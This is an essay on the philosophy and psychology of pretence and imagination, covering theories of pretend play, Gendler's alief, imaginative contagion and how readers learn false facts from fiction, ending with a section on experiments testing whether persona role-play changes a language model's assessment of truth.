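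Langland-Hassan defends the odd-sounding idea that someone can pretend that a banana is a telephone without representing it as one. He compares pretending to insinuating. Bob can insinuate that the governor is a crook, whether or not he believes it, and nobody thinks he needs an "insinuation box" for the claim. He might just want his listener to believe it. "Pretend" takes the same kind of "that" clause as "insinuate", so grammar alone is no reason to think that the pretended claim is stored anywhere.

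The same applies to reasoning about hypothetical cases. Writing in 2012, Langland-Hassan asked what would happen if the Chicago Cubs won baseball's World Series, which they hadn't done since 1908. A fan already believes that winning teams jump for joy and get a parade. She can conclude that there would be a parade in Chicago without ever representing the Cubs as having won. (They did win, in 2016.)

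Langland-Hassan argues that a child can store facts about a long game separately and use only the relevant ones. At a tea party, the child then doesn't have to put every event into the "if" clause ("if you had poured the tea, and put out a biscuit, and complimented Teddy's outfit…"). People do this all the time. For example, when Bob's friends hear that he is at the airport, they will assume that he is travelling, unless they remember that he works there.

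### Inventions that no belief supports

Pretenders also make things up. If people are asked to imagine that Bob was in New York yesterday and is in London today, most will assume he took a plane, because they believe that people who travel that far that fast usually do. But someone might decide that he teleported or flapped his arms to get there. Nobody believes Bob would probably have travelled in either of these ways, so a theory built on beliefs about what would probably happen seems unable to explain these inventions.

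Langland-Hassan answers that the person has added a new premise. She now asks what would follow if Bob had teleported from New York to London, rather than just what would follow if he had gone there. Likewise, a child can add a tornado to the tea party because she wants one, then use what she believes about tornadoes to work out what happens to the cups. This account is more informative than Nichols and Stich's Script Elaborator, the component they added to fill in such details. But it doesn't explain why she thought of a tornado, or how people come up with ideas that surprise them.

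The reply also shows how heavily this theory relies on "if". To ask what a tornado would do, the child must represent a tornado at the tea party, at least as part of a question. To keep the game going, she must remember that "we are acting as if the cups are full". Phrases like "as if" therefore work rather like Leslie's quotation marks. But everyone needs "if" for ordinary thinking anyway, whereas Leslie adds a special mechanism and a concept that he takes to be innate.

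Another doubt is whether two-year-olds can reason in this way. Langland-Hassan cites studies of three- and four-year-olds, but some of the children at Leslie's tea party were only just over two. Nichols and Stich's theory also needs such "if" beliefs, so evidence that two-year-olds could pretend well but could not yet form them would be a serious problem for both theories, and especially for Langland-Hassan's, which has no other way to explain pretence. Stich and Tarzia think his theory will also struggle to explain why autistic people tend to have difficulty both with pretence and with understanding other minds. Langland-Hassan's 2012 paper left that question for later.

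In *Explaining Imagination*, Langland-Hassan (2020) extends his approach from pretence to hypothetical reasoning, fiction and creativity, and adds judgements and decisions to his list of the ordinary states that make up imagining. The philosopher Alon Chasid, commenting on the book, notes that it doesn't equate imagining something with believing that same thing, and Langland-Hassan agrees that people can usually tell the two apart. Critics still object that people can imagine whatever they like but can't choose what to believe. For pretence, his answer was that people can choose which questions to think about, though not what to believe about them. That answer works well for the tornado example, but less obviously for a reader absorbed in a novel.

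### Place, mark and content

On all three theories, a child who pretends a banana is a phone and says hello to Daddy still believes it is a banana. The theories differ over what else is in her mind.

| Theory | What the child represents | What separates it from a belief that the banana is a telephone |
|---|---|---|
| Nichols and Stich | "This is a telephone", in the Possible World Box | The place where she stores it |
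| Leslie | "I am pretending of this banana that 'it is a telephone'", among her beliefs | The mark on the inner claim |
| Langland-Hassan | "If this were a telephone, it would make sense to say hello", among her beliefs | The content, which is true of a banana |

Leslie's theory and the box theory both stop the inner claim, "it is a telephone", from acting as a belief, so the complaint that Leslie's mark is just a box is right about that claim. But Leslie puts the claim inside a larger one that the child does believe. In this respect his theory is closer to Langland-Hassan's, in which the child also believes something true about a game.

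The theories also differ over how a child could come to believe that the banana really was a telephone. On Nichols and Stich's account, a claim from the workspace would have to get into the Belief Box. On Leslie's, the child would have to lose the quotation marks around the claim and the record of who was pretending. On Langland-Hassan's, the child never holds the claim on its own, so she would have to drop the "if" or "as if" from a belief that was true when she formed it.

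A language model that has written a story about life in the sun could likewise represent "beings live in the sun" and keep it apart from its own assessment, or it could represent "in this story, beings live in the sun". The second claim is true, and the model could use it to continue the story without changing its assessment of the sun.

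## When imagining has the effects of believing

The box theory, Leslie's marks and Langland-Hassan's "if" beliefs all explain why a child at a pretend tea party doesn't believe that the cups are full. Tamar Szabó Gendler accepts that people usually keep pretence and belief apart, but she argues that imagining something often changes what they see, feel and do in ways we would expect only from perceiving or believing it. She also argues that philosophers had looked at too few examples to notice how common this is.

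### Mirroring, quarantining and contagion

Gendler described two normal features of pretence in a 2003 paper, *On the Relation between Pretense and Belief*. The first is mirroring, in which the unspecified parts of a pretence follow the pattern of the real world. The children at Leslie's party worked out without being told that the upturned cup was now "empty", because they knew how real cups behave. The second is quarantining, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a woman who imagines winning the lottery but doesn't expect a million dollars in her account.

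Mirroring is limited because imagined situations have gaps (there may be no answer to how much tea has spilled) and because people laugh at imagined disasters. When quarantining fails, the result is contagion, the subject of Gendler's *Imaginative contagion* (2006). Contagion is broader than leakage because it can change people's moods, how they walk or what they give to charity, as well as their sincere answers.

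### How well the examples have held up

Gendler drew her examples from visual imagery, motor imagery, emotions about fiction and social priming. In social priming, a passing thought about a kind of person or situation is supposed to change later behaviour.

There is good evidence from vision that imagining something can have some of the same effects as seeing it. After staring at a waterfall, people see the rocks beside it drift upwards, because their visual system has adapted to downward motion. Winawer, Huk and Boroditsky (2010) asked people to imagine motion in one direction for a long time, then showed them real moving patterns. The participants were more likely than usual to see the patterns moving the opposite way, as if they had been watching real motion. Imagining and seeing apparently use some of the same direction-sensitive circuits in the brain. This contagion occurs at a very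 low level and doesn't require anyone to believe the imagined motion was real.

Landau, Libkuman and Wildman (2002) studied motor imagery by asking people to imagine lifting a heavy object and then estimate how much they could lift. These people gave higher estimates than people who hadn't imagined the lift. The effect appeared in all five experiments, which varied how often people imagined lifting and how heavy the imagined object was. Imagining the lift changed what participants believed about their strength, but it didn't make them believe they had just lifted something. Some of the extra confidence may have been justified, since mental practice improves performance in sports from darts to kayaking.

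In the philosopher Kendall Walton's standard example of emotion about fiction, Charles shrieks and grips his chair when green slime in a horror film heads for the camera, though he knows he is safe. *The Prima Facie View of Perceptual Imagination* (Rivadulla-Duró, 2025) reviews evidence that such feelings can outlast the imagining. In an experiment by Benoit and colleagues, people imagined someone they liked or disliked in a neutral place, such as a living room, and their feelings about the person carried over to the place. Therapists use the same tendency to treat fears. A patient who is afraid of dogs repeatedly imagines meeting one that doesn't bite until the fear subsides, and is then less afraid of real dogs, despite knowing that they have learned nothing new about dogs. In some studies, imagined encounters worked as well as real ones.

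Social priming is the weak part of Gendler's case. One of her examples builds on the finding that people are slower to help when others who could help are present. In *Crowded minds*, Garcia, Weaver and colleagues (2002) asked some participants to imagine being in a group and others to imagine being with one other person. Those who imagined the group later pledged significantly less money to charity.

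Several famous results in the same tradition have since failed to replicate. In 1998 Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg reported that people who had been thinking about professors did 13% better on a trivia test than people who had been thinking about football hooligans. Forty laboratories collected data for a *Registered Replication Report* (2018). In the 23 that met all the criteria for the main analysis, with 4,493 participants, the difference between the groups was 0.14%. In 1996 Bargh and colleagues reported that people walked more slowly after exposure to words about old age. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) puts the original effects at 1.04 and 0.79 standard deviations, which is very large for such a slight cause. FORRT's *Automaticity of social behavior*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the finding.

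These failures don't directly refute the study of imagined groups. Reading words about old age isn't the same as imagining being old, although the professor study comes closer because people wrote about a professor's life. *Priming Effects on Commitment to Help and on Real Helping Behavior* gives the imagined-group study some later support, reporting that thinking about being in a group made people less willing to commit to helping. But Garcia, Weaver and colleagues (2009), in *Dual effects of implicit bystanders*, found that an imagined group can either reduce helping or increase it, depending on the situation. An effect that can go either way is easier to find by chance, so it would be unwise to rely on this one without a replication on the scale of the professor study. The evidence from vision and phobias doesn't depend on the effect of imagined groups.

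### Whether the imagined content becomes a belief

One could say that Charles briefly believes in the slime, or that his feelings and behaviour change while his beliefs stay the same.

Psychologists and philosophers who follow Spinoza hold a strong version of the first position, that people can't consider a claim without believing it at first and have to make an effort to reject it afterwards. Rivadulla-Duró replies that people with a phobia of dogs have usually considered the claim that dogs are harmless many times, often because their relatives keep telling them so, and it hasn't cured them. Picturing a harmless dog does help. This is a good reason to doubt that belief explains contagion in phobias, although people may still be too ready to believe false statements they read in stories.

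People sometimes come to believe what they imagined. Shidlovski, Schul and Mayo (2014) cite an experiment in which people imagined a childhood event, such as breaking a window with their hands, and were later more confident that it had happened to them. Presumably they mistook a memory of imagining it for a memory of the event.

In other cases, imagining something changes a related belief, though people don't believe the imagined thing itself. In a study around the time of the 1976 American presidential election, voters who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did voters who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. The usual explanation is that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can picture it, and picturing it once makes it easier to picture again. This counts as leakage, because imagining a victory is no evidence that it will happen.

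Shidlovski and colleagues also looked for changes that people wouldn't report. They guided participants through imagining an event, then timed them as they sorted sentences using two keys. Participants were faster when sentences about the imagined event shared a key with true sentences than with false ones, even though they acknowledged that the event hadn't happened. Shidlovski's team concluded that imagining an event raises its "implicit truth value". But imagining the event might only have made the sentences more familiar, and the truth probes that researchers use on language models have a similar weakness.

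### Alief

In March 2007 a glass-floored walkway opened at the Grand Canyon, extending 70 feet from the rim, 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. A reporter saw one woman gripping the side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, afraid to move towards the middle. In *Alief and Belief* (2008), Gendler says that visitors who walk out onto the glass must believe it will hold, since nobody would step onto it otherwise. But she says they also have an "alief", part of which she expresses as "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

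An alief is an automatic, associative response that can conflict with belief. It combines a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. Here, these are the look of a cliff edge, fear and an urge to retreat. Gendler argues that more familiar explanations don't fit. The frightened visitor isn't deceiving herself, because she will readily say that the floor is safe. She isn't allowing for a small risk either, just as Charles doesn't leave the cinema relieved to have escaped the slime. Nor has she forgotten that the glass is solid. The psychologist Paul Rozin gave people some fudge, then offered them two more pieces, one shaped like dog faeces. They were reluctant to eat that piece although they knew it was fudge.

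Aliefs can arise whatever the source of their content, so imagining a tiger in the kitchen can make someone hesitate at the door. Gendler can therefore explain contagion without saying that the imagined content has become a belief. If we asked the woman on the walkway whether the floor would hold, her answer would not reveal her alief. Similarly, a role might affect a language model's tone or actions without changing its factual answers.

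Critics question whether the fear and the hesitation require a new kind of mental state. In *Some Questions for Tamar Szabó Gendler*, Doggett points out that everyone can agree that the sight of the drop produces fear and an urge to step back, and he asks what we gain by treating the three as parts of a single state. Gendler replies that needing three terms to describe something doesn't show that it is made of three things. She also suggests that belief and imagination may develop out of such patterns of association.

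Her reply shows that alief could be a single state, but gives little reason to think it is. The parts seem able to occur separately, since the security guard sees the same drop as the visitors but presumably got used to it long ago. Gendler could say that the guard's alief has changed, but Rivadulla-Duró objects that Gendler doesn't explain how aliefs change, and that any explanation would probably have to appeal to associations between the parts.

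Rivadulla-Duró's own theory uses only those associations. When someone pictures a dog, the mind processes the image as it would the sight of a real one. Associative memory, which identifies what is in the image, works the same way whether the image came from the eyes or the imagination. A patient who repeatedly pictures a friendly dog therefore weakens the association between dogs and fear, and this carries over to real dogs. The theory explains both lasting and momentary changes without an extra mental state, so it seems preferable for visual imagery. It explains less about effects of imagining that don't involve mental images.

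### Immersion and the continuum view

Actors sometimes seem to come closer to believing than Charles does. The comedian Jim Carrey thought of himself as Andy Kaufman while playing him in a film. In 2013 the philosopher Susanna Schellenberg argued that imagination and belief lie on a continuum, so that an actor who becomes immersed in a part starts out imagining and ends up with attitudes somewhere between the two. This view is attractive because immersion seems to come in degrees, with no obvious moment when an actor stops merely imagining. Nichols and Stich's theory, which gives pretence a separate workspace, seems to allow no such intermediate states.

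Shen-yi Liao and Tyler Doggett replied in 2014 that immersed actors are still only imagining, but have stopped being aware of it. In his questions for Gendler, Doggett gives the example of Bob, a six-year-old obsessed with trolls. Bob acts like a troll all day, and when he wonders what to eat he thinks of rotting flesh. The pretence is vivid and drives much of his behaviour, yet he knows that he believes he is a person.

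Bob's case shows that imagining can be vivid and guide action without being partly belief. It doesn't show that this is true of every immersed actor. Asking an actor what he believes wouldn't settle the matter, because a serious question may break the immersion. A better test would be whether the role affects his other beliefs. An actor who partly believed he was Kaufman should half expect his own mother not to recognise him. If he has no such expectation, Liao and Doggett's simpler explanation is enough.

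### Actors and players who carry a character over

Some performers find that a character still affects them after the performance. Alex Fisher's *Infectious Imagination* (2024) quotes Allen, a theatre student who caught himself going around campus with his character's walk and bad attitude. Isaac Butler, a former actor, remembered hating the person he became in rehearsal and staring at a wall for hours after performances, trying to get back to normal.

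Fisher distinguishes immediate contagion, as when an actor stays gloomy after performing in a tragedy, from delayed contagion, in which the character's ways of thinking return days later. Fisher thinks the immediate kind comes from the close similarity between immersed acting and really having the character's attitudes, and the delayed kind from habit. Habit fits Allen's case well because he had practised the walk. He also noticed what he was doing and worried about it, so there is no sign that he believed he was the character.

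*Self-Involving Imagination* (Fisher, 2023) uses "contagion" only for attitudes that people pick up from a role without thinking them fitting. It uses "export" for attitudes that people adopt because they seem right for real life. Butler's case was contagion, because he hated what he was taking on. A player who tries out a more patient character and decides that patience suits her has exported it.

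The experimental evidence is harder to interpret. In virtual-reality studies by Yee and Bailenson, people who had controlled tall avatars later negotiated more confidently outside the virtual world than people who had controlled short ones. These studies are close enough to social priming to call for the same caution. In older experiments, after pretending to make a public statement against their own opinion, people moved towards the opinion they had expressed. Some may have been persuaded by arguments they thought of while preparing, which would be closer to learning than to contagion.

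Fisher thinks that people rarely acquire horrific attitudes from a role, partly because they resist imagining themselves with such attitudes. When they do imagine having them, they can deliberately quarantine those attitudes. Dramatherapists use "de-roling" to do this. After a session, participants take off masks or costumes and say how they differ from the person they were playing. Fisher suggests that contagion is common among actors partly because the theatre uses such techniques less. Fisher may be right, but actors also rehearse the same part for weeks, which on Fisher's account might be enough to form the habit.

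## How people learn false facts from stories

Allen, the theatre student who walked around campus the way his character did, showed no sign of believing anything false because of it. But readers of fiction sometimes do come to believe false things. For example, a reader might see a character say that Oslo is the capital of Finland, and later write "Oslo" on a quiz question about Finland's capital. This is closer to leakage than most imaginative contagion is, because the story has changed a sincere answer.

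### The standard experiment

In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) asked people to read short stories that mentioned facts about the real world, then tested their general knowledge. *Facts from Fiction* (Houts, 2021) credits them with starting this line of research.

1. Participants read several stories. Each fact comes in three versions, and different participants get different ones. In the correct version of one story, a character says he wants to cross "the Pacific, the world's largest ocean". In the misleading version he says "the Atlantic, the world's largest ocean", and in the neutral version just "the world's largest ocean".
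2. They spend a few minutes on an unrelated task, such as a visual puzzle, so that the stories are no longer fresh in their minds.
3. They take a test with open questions such as "What is the largest ocean in the world?", mixed with questions about facts that never came up in the stories.

The neutral version shows how often people would give the wrong answer anyway. Marsh and her colleagues found that reading a fact in a story made people more likely to give it as an answer, whether it was right or wrong, obscure or fairly well known. A later experiment measured the effect in 72 undergraduates, who read stories covering 24 of the same facts. The experimenters told them to leave a question blank if they didn't know the answer.

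| Version in the story | Gave the false answer (e.g. "Atlantic") | Gave the correct answer (e.g. "Pacific") |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.5% | 51.4% |
| Neutral | 4.6% | 30.6% |
| Misleading | 36.5% | 21.2% |

Measured against the neutral version, the leakage rate is 36.5% minus 4.6%, or about 32 percentage points, which is a large effect for a few words in a story. But correct answers fell by only about 9 points, so on balance about 70% of the extra false answers replaced blanks or other mistakes. The misleading versions mostly filled gaps in people's knowledge. The correct versions filled the same gaps with true facts, raising correct answers by about 21 points.

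Reading the stories more than once increased the effect in Marsh's experiments. After a week, the effect was strongest for questions that participants had already answered in the first session, perhaps because writing down an answer helps people remember it, even when it is wrong.

### Facts that readers already knew

Novelists usually get capital cities right, so by the standard that Currie and colleagues apply to historical novels, a reader who doesn't know the capital of Finland may reasonably believe a character who names it. The experimenters made their stories less reliable than most fiction, so some of the readers' errors are bad luck.

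This excuse doesn't apply to readers who already knew the right answer. Fazio, Barber and colleagues tested such readers in *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013). Participants answered general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence, then two weeks later read stories containing errors such as "Franklin invented the light bulb". On a later test, they repeated errors from the stories in answer to questions they had previously got right, even those they had answered with the highest confidence. The effect was as large for facts they had known as for facts they hadn't.

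This is the clearest evidence of leakage in the trivia experiments. Someone who is certain that Edison invented the light bulb has no good reason to change her mind because a character in a story mentions Franklin. However, she may still know that it was Edison and fail to use that knowledge during the test.

A reader might also repeat an error because she thinks the test is about the story. Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013), in *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, guarded against this by telling participants to judge whether each statement was true "in everyday life". The participants had read a 19-page story in which characters discussed 16 topics, such as whether seat belts save lives. In a separate check, students had picked the correct version of these claims 92% of the time. The story's readers still made twice as many wrong judgements about claims they had read in false form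 as about claims they had read in true form.

That comparison can't show how much of the difference came from false claims causing errors and how much from true claims preventing them. *Story stimuli for instantiating true and false beliefs about the world* (Salovich, Imundo and Rapp, 2022) therefore compared both with judgements people made without reading anything on the subject. The stories were 125 to 150 words, and each described an everyday conversation, such as one with a neighbour. False claims increased errors and true claims reduced them. After reading false claims, people were also less confident in their correct judgements and more confident in their incorrect ones. A test that counted only right and wrong answers would miss this effect on readers who still answered correctly.

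### Persuasion by what characters claim

Psychologists have separately studied how fiction changes people's opinions on subjects such as seat belts and mental illness. In 1997 Deborah Prentice, Richard Gerrig and Daniel Bailis gave students a story in which the characters made false claims, such as that mental illness is contagious. The story was set either at the students' own university or at another one. Only the students who read about the other university became more inclined to accept the false claims. Prentice and her colleagues concluded that readers accept a story's claims unless something prompts them to examine those claims, as a familiar setting does.

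In 1999, Christian Wheeler, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock repeated the work of Prentice's team. They again found that fiction changed beliefs, but did not find that a familiar setting protected readers. It is therefore safer to rely on the general finding than on the explanation Prentice's team gave for it.

Calling a story fiction may do little to weaken its influence. Liao and Gendler describe research in which the same narrative changed readers' beliefs as much when they thought it was a television drama script as when they thought it was a news transcript. This result is hard to explain if simply knowing that a story is fiction is enough to keep it separate from what people believe.

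Markus Appel and Tobias Richter (2007) tested whether the influence lasts. They gave 81 people either a story containing false claims about the real world or a control story, then measured some people's beliefs immediately and others' two weeks later. The false claims had a large effect immediately and a larger one after two weeks. Readers were also less certain of their beliefs just after reading, but their certainty had returned to its usual level two weeks later. Perhaps readers at first discounted the claims because they came from a story, then forgot why they had discounted them. If the effect does grow, an immediate test would understate the harm. But 81 people is a small sample to split between two stories and two delays, and comparing the size of two effects takes far more data than detecting either one.

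Stories have a modest effect on beliefs on average. In a meta-analysis, Kurt Braddock and James Dillard (2016) found a correlation of about 0.17 between exposure to a narrative and holding beliefs that fit it, which means exposure accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in those beliefs. Many of the narratives in such research are true stories or health campaigns, so the figure doesn't measure how much people come to believe claims from fiction.

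It isn't clear that the story form itself persuades people. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* gives reasons on both sides. A reader absorbed in a plot may have less access to what she knows and so miss errors, but she may also pay less attention to passing details and forget them. *You don't have to tell a story!* reports three experiments in which correcting false beliefs with a story worked no better than presenting the same information as plain facts. People might therefore pick up errors just as readily from an encyclopedia that contained them. Fiction is odd because readers know that its writers are free to make things up, yet this knowledge does little to protect them.

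### Forgetting where a claim came from

One explanation for these errors is that people remember a claim longer than they remember its source. A reader who recalls "the Atlantic is the largest ocean" but not the sailor who said it cannot tell that it came from a story. Psychologists call working out where a memory came from "source monitoring". Nichols and Stich's box keeps no record of sources, so it could keep the sailor's claim separate from the reader's beliefs while she read the story and still not stop her from believing it a month later.

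Source confusion would explain why false claims had more influence after two weeks in Appel and Richter's study, but it doesn't fit the trivia experiments very well. Marsh's participants usually knew they had used information from the stories. They also tended to believe they had known it before the experiment, even when it was a false answer that hardly anyone gave without reading the story. So they remembered the real source but also wrongly credited their earlier knowledge.

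A study of children provides further evidence against source confusion as the main cause. Fazio and Marsh (2008) read stories containing correct and incorrect facts to children in the early school years. Children of all ages learned from the correct facts, but only the older ones repeated the errors on a later test. The older children were also better at remembering where they had heard things. If forgetting the source caused the errors, the younger children should have made more of them. Fazio and Marsh suggest that the older children formed better memories of the false facts.

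In *Memory of fictional information* (2023), Gander and colleagues argue that source monitoring alone couldn't keep fact and fiction apart. They propose that people also reason from the content of a memory and may associate the memory directly with the idea of fiction. Someone who remembers a dragon can know it wasn't real without recalling which book it was in. The association with fiction works like the quotation marks in Leslie's theory, except that it can fade. Neither the content nor the association helps much with the question about the largest ocean, because "Atlantic" is an ordinary answer that doesn't suggest a story.

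### Taking ease for truth

Another explanation is that an answer feels true when it comes to mind easily. If someone has just read "Atlantic" beside "the world's largest ocean", she recalls it quickly when asked which ocean is largest, and takes the speed as a sign that she has known it for years. This would explain why Marsh's participants thought they had known the false facts all along, and why rereading the stories strengthened the effect.

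There is independent evidence that people use ease in this way. Psychologists have long known that repeating a statement makes it seem truer, which they call the illusory truth effect. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that this happens even with statements that people know to be false, although many had assumed that it happened only when people didn't know the answer. For example, reading that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots makes the claim seem truer the next time, even to people who know that the skirt is a kilt. Fazio's team then compared mathematical models of how people make these judgements, and concluded that people sometimes rely on ease even when the relevant knowledge is available. They call this "knowledge neglect".

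Judging claims by ease is often sensible, since people generally hear true things more often than false ones. *More than true or false* describes Nadia Brashier and Elizabeth Marsh's proposal that people also judge truth intuitively by how often claims in general turn out to be true, and by whether a claim fits with what comes to mind. All three guides are useful, but a plausible error can satisfy them. For example, "The Atlantic is the largest ocean" feels familiar, comes from a text that is otherwise accurate about the world, and fits with the fact that the Atlantic is very large.

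Ease seems to explain the trivia results better than forgetting the source does, because it accounts for errors by people who remember the story. It explains changes of opinion less well. Someone who has read several paragraphs of argument about seat belts may have changed her mind because she found the argument convincing, which has little to do with ease.

### Whether understanding a claim means believing it

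The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed a more radical explanation, the Spinozan view that people automatically accept a claim when they understand it and need effort to reject it. Descartes thought that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to accept it. If Gilbert is right, a reader believes every sentence of a novel for at least a moment, and keeps believing those she doesn't make the effort to reject.

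Gilbert saw that the two views make different predictions about people who are interrupted just after understanding a claim. On Descartes's view, they should have no opinion about it, while on Spinoza's they should believe it, even if they have just learned that it is false.

Gilbert, Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone (1990) tested this by asking people to learn supposed Hopi words from sentences such as "A monishna is a star". After each sentence, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. On some trials, participants then had to press a button when they heard a tone. Later they judged whether each sentence had been true or false. The interruption raised the share of false sentences they remembered as true from about a fifth to about a third, but it did not make them more likely to remember true sentences as false. Spinoza's view predicts this asymmetry.

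Three years later Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Malone asked participants to read reports of robberies, in which false statements appeared in red, and then recommend prison sentences. Some participants read false statements that made the crime sound worse, and others read ones that made it sound less serious. Among those who could give the reports their full attention, the recommended sentences differed by only about a year between the two versions. Those who also had to watch for a particular digit on the screen recommended about 11 years when the false statements made the crime sound worse, compared with about 6 when they made it sound less serious. The false statements had evidently influenced these distracted readers despite being marked as false.

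Later experimenters found conditions in which the effect disappears. Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov (2005) noticed that learning that a monishna is not a star tells a person almost nothing, so there is little to remember. Learning that someone doesn't own a television is more informative, because it suggests an unusual sort of person. When learning that a statement was false was informative in this way, interruption didn't lead people to remember the statement as true.

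Richter, Sascha Schroeder and Britta Wöhrmann (2009) pointed out that nobody has background knowledge about monishnas. They used claims that people could check against what they knew, such as "soft soap is edible", and found that interruption did not stop people from rejecting the false ones. Chris Street and Daniel Richardson (2015) objected to how Gilbert had measured belief. Participants who had to choose between "true" and "false" leaned towards "true", but this bias went away when they could say they were unsure. On Descartes's view, we would expect this of somebody interrupted before making up her mind.

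Together, these results are strong evidence against the claim that people automatically believe whatever they understand. Gilbert could reply that people with relevant knowledge also believe a false claim at first but reject it very quickly. He may be right, but that would make his view much harder to test, and a belief that lasts a fraction of a second wouldn't explain why readers give wrong answers later. A weaker claim still holds: people tend to answer "true" when they have little information and must give a verdict.

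Accept-first also fits poorly with the story experiments. If rejecting a claim takes effort, people with more time and attention should reject more errors. But when experimenters presented stories more slowly, readers repeated more errors. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, rewrote their stories at the reading level of 11- and 12-year-olds so that students would have more attention for noticing mistakes, and this made no difference. The readers apparently had the capacity to check what they read but didn't use it.

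It is still unclear why people who reject "soft soap is edible" so readily accept "the Atlantic, the world's largest ocean". The reason may be that the sailor doesn't assert that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, but mentions it while saying what he wants to do, much as the concierge mentioned the closed pool while expressing regret. Houts describes a well-known example in which experimenters asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. According to the theory that Houts favours, readers check each new idea against what it calls to mind, and stop when the match is good enough. They miss the errors about Moses and the Atlantic because they associate Moses with Noah and the Atlantic with the Pacific, but they notice the one about soap because they have no such association between soap and food.

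### What protects readers

Marsh and Fazio warned students that the stories contained errors, but this did not reduce how often the students repeated the errors. Rapp and colleagues note that warnings after reading have also failed, and that even pointing out which statements might be wrong has not helped.

Making readers check for errors as they read did help, although people don't usually read novels that way. When Marsh and Fazio asked students to press a key each time they noticed an error, the students repeated fewer errors, though they still repeated some. According to Dreyer's (2013) summary of the experiments on the blog OnFiction, readers still repeated 5% of the errors they had caught. Rapp's participants made substantially fewer mistakes when they had to correct the errors, which forced them to recall the right answer. *The Potential Benefits of Truth Checking as a Learning Activity*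 (Arcos, Hausman and Storm, 2023) lists four studies in which checking for truth reduced the misinformation people acquired.

Prior knowledge protects people from a story's errors if they have studied it recently. *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors* describes experiments in which people went over the correct answers either a few minutes or a week before reading misleading stories. Studying the answers a few minutes beforehand made readers less likely to repeat the errors. Surprisingly, having to produce the answers themselves didn't protect people, although this should also have brought the knowledge to mind. Liao and Gendler describe a similar result with films, where positive depictions of smoking increased young people's intention to smoke unless an anti-smoking message came first. A specific message about the subject may work where a general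 warning to be careful doesn't.

Implausible errors are also less dangerous. Houts describes experiments by Scott Hinze and colleagues with stories that named the wrong man as Abraham Lincoln's assassin. Readers were quite likely to repeat "Lee Oswald", who shot President Kennedy, but much less likely to repeat "Andrew Johnson", who was Lincoln's vice-president. We would expect this if readers accept whatever is close enough to the truth. It also means that the errors readers accept are the ones that they, or anyone they repeat them to, are least likely to notice later.

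The evidence on whether readers consider who is speaking is less consistent. In the experiment with 72 undergraduates, some stories had a studious narrator with an excellent memory and others had a forgetful, careless one. Participants repeated 41% of the reliable narrator's errors and 32% of the unreliable narrator's. A follow-up experiment opened with a full page about the narrator's character and kept reminding readers of it, and the figures were 53% and 39%. Readers evidently trusted the careless narrator less, but they still repeated many of her errors.

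Houts's narrators revealed their unreliability through blunders, such as calling the pilgrims' ship the *Titanic*, before they reached the fact being tested. Readers were no less likely to absorb a later error, but they were less likely to benefit from a later true statement. Her results may differ from those of other experimenters because she left readers to work out that the narrator was unreliable, as they usually must in ordinary fiction, whereas the others told them repeatedly.

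Readers seem to pick up fewer false facts from fantastical stories than from realistic ones. Houts reports that Rapp and colleagues found a weaker effect when the errors appeared in stories with elements such as dragons and witches. A strange setting may remind readers to keep track of where a claim came from, or it may make the story seem an unreliable source for facts such as geography. In either case, readers are reasonably using the type of story as evidence about which of its claims apply to the real world.

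Young children are selective about what they learn from stories. Rebekah Richert and Erin Smith (2011) found that preschoolers were more likely to solve a real-life problem with a solution from a story about real people than with one from a fantasy. Caren Walker, Alison Gopnik and Patricia Ganea (2015) told 108 preschoolers stories that contained an unfamiliar claim about cause and effect. The children were more willing to extend the claim to the real world when the story was realistic, and they became better at telling the two kinds of story apart between the ages of three and five. But a child who learns nothing from fantasy will also miss whatever is true in it, such as the lessons about sharing or counting that many picture books teach through talking animals.

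## The view that role-play leaves a model's assessment of truth in place

People who know that Edison invented the light bulb sometimes name Franklin as the inventor after reading a story that credits him. Pre-training gives some reason to expect language models to do better, because it teaches them to continue texts by authors who disagree on many subjects. A model has to predict what a Victorian naturalist would write about light while retaining what modern physicists say about it. When it plays the naturalist, it may therefore only be predicting what he would say, without changing its own assessment of his claims.

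If role-play leaves a model's assessment of truth in place, a truth probe should still score the character's mistakes as false during the role-play, and the model should give them up fairly easily. Sturgeon and colleagues tested both predictions, mainly on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and again on the much smaller Qwen3 8B. They later guessed that "models are very good at pretending to be wrong", although they found that some kinds of training have effects beyond pretending.

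### Mistakes a character would and wouldn't make

Voldemort's views about the real world are hard to determine, so Sturgeon's team used historical characters, whose mistakes are easier to establish. In 1882 Charles Darwin would have believed that light travels through the luminiferous aether, an invisible medium that supposedly filled all of space, and would have rejected the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both claims are false, but the aether claim is "era-believed" and the Sun claim is "era-false". If playing Darwin simply made the model worse at telling true from false, its scores for both claims should rise. If the model took on Darwin's beliefs, only its score for the aether claim should rise.

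The fifteen characters were ten real people, from Thucydides to Richard Nixon, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. The types were included because a famous individual may have disagreed with his or her own era. For each character, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements of each kind, matched by topic. It also wrote true statements that the character would have accepted, such as that species evolve by natural selection, and true statements that the character would have rejected, such as that the continents drift.

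The researchers gave the model a character in four ways, from lightest to heaviest:

1. A system prompt, meaning the developer's standing instructions, tells the model who it is.
2. The context contains up to 32 questions and answers about the character's birthplace, habits and friends, written in the first person without the character's name. This method comes from *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, which reports that Llama begins to identify as the person at around six facts.
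3. In persona fine-tuning, the model trains on 300 answers written in character. The system prompt still names the character during the test.
4. Character training tries to make the character the model's normal way of behaving.

System prompts and persona fine-tuning produced convincing characters, and Llama gave the character's identity at least 98% of the time. The biographical facts worked only about half the time, even with 32 of them. They worked much better for famous people than for obscure ones.

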